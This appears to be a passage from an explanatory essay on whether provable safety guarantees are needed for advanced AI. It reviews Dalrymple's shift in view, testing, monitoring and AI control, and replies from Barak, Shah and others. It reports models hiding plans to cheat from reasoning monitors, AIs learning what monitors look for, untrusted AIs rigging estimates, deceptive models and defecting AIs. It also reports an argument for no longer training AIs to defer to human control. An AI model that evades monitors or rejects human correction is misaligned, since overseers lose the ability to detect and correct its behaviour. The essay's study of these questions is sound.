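One reason is China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025. China has been trying to end its dependence on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that factories need to produce these chips. Dalrymple thinks the effort "completely ruins game theory" whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will. He didn't spell out the steps, but a government that expects to have plenty of chips soon presumably has less to gain from agreeing to slow down.

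His other reason fits the table above. He thinks that if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50 per cent, they would very easily agree not to build the dangerous AI. But the risk isn't common knowledge, and he thinks it has been falling since about 2024. Some companies and governments would now prefer racing to a universal slowdown, which is the deadlock in the bottom row.

This is a judgement about governments and companies, and Dalrymple keeps it separate from the question of whether the gate would work. He told Labenz that he still thought the idea was technically feasible. He believes people could build a convincing safety case for a contained superintelligence, provided they used it only where humans can reliably check the specification of what counts as a hazard.

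Timing complicates the distinction. In 2022 Dalrymple expected the work to take five to ten years, while the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years was more likely. Dalrymple now thinks even his own estimate is too slow, because a strategy for preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence would already have to be ready. A treaty that delayed superintelligence could give the researchers time to finish, but such a treaty is harder to negotiate without a finished method.

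Governments' refusal to require a gate wouldn't show that the gate would fail, just as people's refusal to take a vaccine doesn't show that the vaccine doesn't work. But a vaccine has usually passed trials before anyone refuses it, whereas nobody has built a gate for a general AI, so Dalrymple's confidence is still a prediction. The objections to world models and specifications would also remain even if every government signed a treaty.

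He thinks the politics might change if a serious warning that people couldn't blame on misuse convinced governments that the risk was much higher than they thought, but he considers this unlikely. He is more hopeful about a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would keep their most capable models from the public and allow only vetted organisations to use them. Both countries could accept this because they would remain free to compete militarily and economically.

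Such an agreement would make it harder for terrorists and criminals to use the best AI, but it would not satisfy premise 7, because the vetted organisations would still use that AI without a gate. Since Dalrymple no longer expects people to prevent rogue AI, he wants trustworthy AIs to use ARIA's tools to prove things to one another, so that they can cooperate to defend against rogue AI.

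## Whether anything short of a guarantee reduces the risk

Dalrymple's new plan relies on AIs that nobody has proved trustworthy. This is hard to reconcile with premise 6, that no other method gives assurance comparable to a guarantee, and it contradicts the extreme conclusion that nothing else reduces the risk at all.

### What testing can establish

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower, its developers would need about three million miles without a failure.

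A good test record is also hard to rely on for a general AI, because the AI could face untested inputs, deceive its testers, or encounter new conditions, which a powerful AI would itself help to create. Dalrymple similarly argues in his ARIA thesis that red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make a model misbehave, takes too much human effort to do on a large scale and reveals little about anything the red team didn't try.

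But the 2024 paper describes how developers could learn more from tests. They could attack the system deliberately, randomly vary the conditions of a simulation, or study the model's internal workings (interpretability). They could also combine several detectors whose failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues think these methods together could support much stronger safety bounds than developers can give today, but they don't expect the bounds to be strong enough for AIs that could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe.

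Methods that fall short of a guarantee, such as testing, can still lower the risk a lot, depending on how much of the danger they can reveal. Suppose an untested AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, of which 12 points come from ordinary mistakes and 8 from deception that no test can reveal. If tests find three-quarters of the mistakes and the developers fix them, the risk falls by almost half, to 3 + 8 = 11 per cent.

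Fixing what tests reveal can also backfire. Nathan Labenz raised an example from OpenAI's research when he interviewed Dalrymple on The Cognitive Revolution. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and penalise it for planning to cheat. If cheating still earns a reward, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20 per cent, it would fall to 14 per cent instead of 11 if a third of the fixes only taught the AI to hide its faults. If all of them did, the risk would stay at 20 per cent, and the developers would wrongly believe they had lowered it. So each method needs its own evidence that it reduces the risk, and premise 6 can't establish in advance whether it does.

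### Estimates of harm without a proof

A middle position between ordinary testing and proof is to have a system estimate the probability that an action would cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio, one of the 2024 paper's core authors, has proposed using an AI that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own to do this.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept such estimates as a form of guaranteed safe AI, especially where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour they want. The first version of Dalrymple's thesis aimed for sound bounds, but the later one also accepts estimates that are only sure to become correct eventually, provided that their developers use adversarial training.

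Suppose an AI's plan for a power grid would cause a disaster in 1 out of every 100,000 possible futures, and society tolerates only 1 in a million. A system that simulates 10,000 futures at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no disaster, so it would probably approve the plan. With 300,000 simulations, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An adversarial search, which looks for futures in which the plan goes wrong, might find a disaster much sooner. But if it finds none, people still don't know whether such futures exist.

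If an untrusted AI produces the estimate, it could cheat by choosing random numbers for which the disaster does not occur in the calculation. Dalrymple's thesis suggests requiring a full record of the calculation, with random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. A simple program could then check, much as a proof checker does, that the AI had followed the procedure and not rigged the estimate. The estimate could still be wrong for other reasons.

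These estimates make premise 6 awkward to state. If they count as guarantees, a guarantee differs from a very good monitor only in degree. If they don't, some of the approaches that the 2024 paper calls guaranteed safe AI also fail to meet the standard. Either way, a system that blocked nine out of ten disastrous plans would lower the risk, unless the AI could reliably tell which plans the system would miss.

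### Working on general AI directly

Hatfield-Dodds criticizes world models, but he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he rejects the idea that people could use AI to write verified tools and do without general AI. He thinks this would be uncompetitive because ordinary software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He expects people to still use general AI for some tasks, so somebody has to deal with the risks. He doesn't think proving things about the general AI itself would solve this, because even a model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

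He also thinks people will turn tools into agents. Someone can ask a tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat. This takes only a "trivial for-loop", which is code that repeats a set of instructions. The argument works against a tool that answers open-ended questions, but not against a verified program that only plans delivery routes, because running it repeatedly doesn't make it useful for anything else. The argument also fails if a gate checks every command sent to the robot. His point about competition is harder to answer. If people are going to run general AIs without a gate anyway, anything that makes those AIs less dangerous is valuable.

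Better monitoring might reduce the risk without a guarantee. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague's remark that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Most AI companies concentrate on getting models to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined terrorist won't give up after a refusal. Many questions are also ambiguous. If 90 per cent of the people who ask something about biology have good reasons, refusing everyone denies them useful answers, whereas flagging the question for investigation affects them little.

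Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a terrorist needs one answer, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals. After 50 independent attempts, the terrorist has a 92 per cent chance of having succeeded. But if a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, the terrorist has only an 8 per cent chance of making all 50 unnoticed. Even a poor monitor can therefore be useful. It would be much less useful against an AI that had worked out what the monitor looks for, since that AI might escape notice every time.

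Barak wants many layers of defence because he doesn't expect one brilliant idea to make AI safe. He also wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power always to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. He thinks interpretability would be useful but not essential. He suspects that the algorithms inside AIs are messy, so a description simple enough for people to understand won't be 99.999 per cent accurate. But it could still show which of two training methods produces more deception.

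Barak's comparison with flying is probably the best historical evidence against the strong reading of premise 6. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold over 50 years, though nobody had a proven model of everything that could go wrong. But Barak uses the example partly as a warning. AI developers don't have 50 years, and a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Engineers could also study each crash before the next flight, which they may not be able to do after an AI catastrophe.

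Barak even says that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and who has more than 50 nuclear bombs. But other countries are far stronger than North Korea, so the comparison is reassuring only if the hostile superintelligence faces other AIs that are at least as strong and on humanity's side.

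Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend), thinks people will see most problems coming. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify his career, but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. For example, he would expect training to teach models to grab short-term rewards, rather than give them the ambitious long-term goals that people worry about, because developers currently train models on tasks lasting a week at most.

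He also expects capabilities to keep growing smoothly relative to the computing power and labour that go into them. Researchers could then study current problems, forecast those of the next year or so, and fix them. He is less confident that a model's tendency to misbehave will change smoothly, since small changes in training can alter it a lot between versions. He accepts that methods that work on weaker AIs might fail once AIs are powerful enough to take over.

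Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely mainly on AI control in the medium term to argue that its Gemini models are safe. In this approach, developers assume that a model may be hostile, use other models they trust to help monitor it, and measure how well the monitoring works. This resembles a gate with a monitor in place of the verifier. Many such monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Shah's median estimate is that this will keep working for another four or five years.

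However, developers who see a problem still have to fix it, which can be difficult. Shah says that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others. His team now needs people to implement known ideas more than it needs new ideas. If AI research speeds up greatly, developers could have very little time between seeing a problem and facing its consequences.

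### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple has become more optimistic than almost anyone who once argued for guarantees. In 2022 he put the probability of doom above 70 per cent. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By his mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, his estimate was below 5 per cent.

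As a child he read Ray Kurzweil and came to expect very intelligent machines to be wise as well. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games and beat the version that had learned from them. This suggested to him that an AI could become extremely capable without absorbing any human values, and he eventually turned to containment and proof.

Language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, start by learning from human writing. Dalrymple says he has questioned new models since GPT-2 to see whether they were becoming wise. Up to and including OpenAI's o3, the answer was mostly no. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first that seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. He thinks Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps backwards but that Fable 5 is "back on track". In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), written with Alfour, he claims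 that somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, models grasped what it means to be good, "rather than merely mirroring human values".

When researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code, it also began to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one line, so that training a model to be good or bad in one way tends to make it good or bad in others. In his view, human writing gives a model a slight inclination towards good, and training strengthens it if a wise enough judge, such as the model itself, assesses the model's answers. If the reward depends only on passing automatic tests, the model learns to pass them by deception and becomes more deceptive in general. He thinks this happened to o3, which he calls a pathological liar.

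The experiment with insecure code is evidence that a model's traits tend to change together. But it also supports pessimism, because it means a small mistake in training can make a model worse in ways nobody intended. Dalrymple expects the market to correct such mistakes because misaligned products don't sell. Labenz wasn't so sure, and buyers can reject a product only for faults they notice.

Dalrymple divides his remaining 5 per cent into five dangers of roughly one point each:

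- He is wrong that AIs converge on wisdom.
- Solar farms outcompete people for the land they need to live on and grow food.
- Somebody uses AI to make an extremely deadly pathogen.
- A country attacks with a military AI that it wrongly believes to be superior.
- Two strong but violent coalitions go to war.

Only the first is mainly about AIs turning out to have bad values. Dalrymple also sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance of a dystopian concentration of power, which he doesn't count as a catastrophe. He thinks biological humans will inevitably lose all their power gradually, but that this needn't be bad. Someone who counts every such loss of power as a catastrophe could accept all his forecasts and still put the probability of doom close to 100 per cent.

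His view of premise 6 has changed completely. He told Labenz that even without a guarantee, the chance of building a misaligned AI would be effectively zero if people mastered every ordinary alignment technique. If humanity could coordinate, he would pause for about 12 years to develop these techniques and bring the total risk down to about 2 per cent.

Dalrymple still has a use for proofs. Labenz worried that AIs might soon do months of work at a time, with perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on their users. Dalrymple proposes having many AIs work together. If each of 20 AIs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that a majority defect on the same day is about 1 in 6 billion billion billion. At least one will almost certainly defect within a year, so the others have to be able to stop it.

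This calculation doesn't hold if the AIs share a flaw. If a shared flaw had a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of making all 20 defect together, the chance of that happening within a year would be about 0.4 per cent, and adding more AIs with the same flaw wouldn't reduce it. Dalrymple therefore wants between 5 and 31 centres of power in the coalition, with models from different companies and instructions that reflect different cultures.

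Proofs would let the coalition's members rely on one another's work. One AI could write an operating system for phones and prove it secure, and the others could check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. These proofs are component guarantees, which are nearly worthless according to the maximalist argument. But a rogue AI can also write correct software, so a valid proof doesn't show that the AI behind it is good. The coalition would have to judge its members' characters some other way. Dalrymple also admits to "a bit of a gap" in his account of how the coalition would get started.

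The weakest part of his case is the evidence that today's models are wise. He calls it "radically empirical" and says he can't transfer it to anyone else, because much of it is his own experience of talking to models. He says listeners would be wrong to change their minds just because he is so convinced. Instead, he suggests that they spend about $50 on access to models without their usual instructions and ask each model how it would like to develop.

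This is still a finite set of questions, so Dalrymple's own objection to evals applies to it. A model that had only learned what wise people say might give the same answers. Labenz also asked him about Andon Labs, whose simulated businesses had shown Claude behaving ruthlessly while GPT models played fair. Dalrymple thinks, but can't prove, that Anthropic caused this by telling Claude during training that it was in an evaluation and that breaking things was good, which taught it that rules don't count in simulations. If he is right, a thoughtful conversation may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it thinks it is in a simulation.

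### Why others think alignment is unsolved

Gabriel Alfour disagreed sharply with Dalrymple in their dialogue and pressed him on what would happen as AIs gained new powers, such as the ability to persuade nine out of ten people to do almost anything in less than five minutes. Dalrymple replied that this ability would be good to have, but only if the AI's morality became robust enough to match, so that nobody could trick it into behaving badly. Even on his view, the goodness he sees in current models isn't enough to make a much more capable AI safe.

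The interviewer raised other doubts in a second dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, saying that many users had reported that Opus 4.5 regularly lied to them or misled them, and that odd training data or an unfamiliar situation might push a model off course even if it had been improving. Dalrymple argued for letting AIs improve themselves faster, because he expects reflection to make them better. One reader called the theory behind this a "promissory note" and asked for the missing details. If the theory is wrong, faster self-improvement would raise the risk.

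Dalrymple would also stop training AIs to defer to human control, since he thinks they now judge right and wrong better than the average person. Barak would instead have AIs follow detailed rules, interpret gaps as an ordinary person would, and leave it to people to change the rules. He acknowledges that this would prevent an AI from disobeying a terrible order on moral grounds. But if Dalrymple is wrong about the models' judgment, his approach would make the mistake much harder to correct.

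Several researchers at Anthropic share some of Dalrymple's optimism but don't accept his conclusion. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, showed worrying signs such as cheating on tests. He told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

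How much this should reassure us depends on whether success with today's models is evidence about superhuman ones. One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that it is, because many pessimists before 2020 expected advanced AI to be a ruthless optimiser, and the AIs people have built seem much more human. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that methods for overseeing AIs had worked better than he expected. But he expects many of these methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

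Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. Both could be right, because if ordinary safety work cut the risk from, say, 25 per cent to 7, AI would still have to become 70,000 times safer to reach a risk of 1 in a million.
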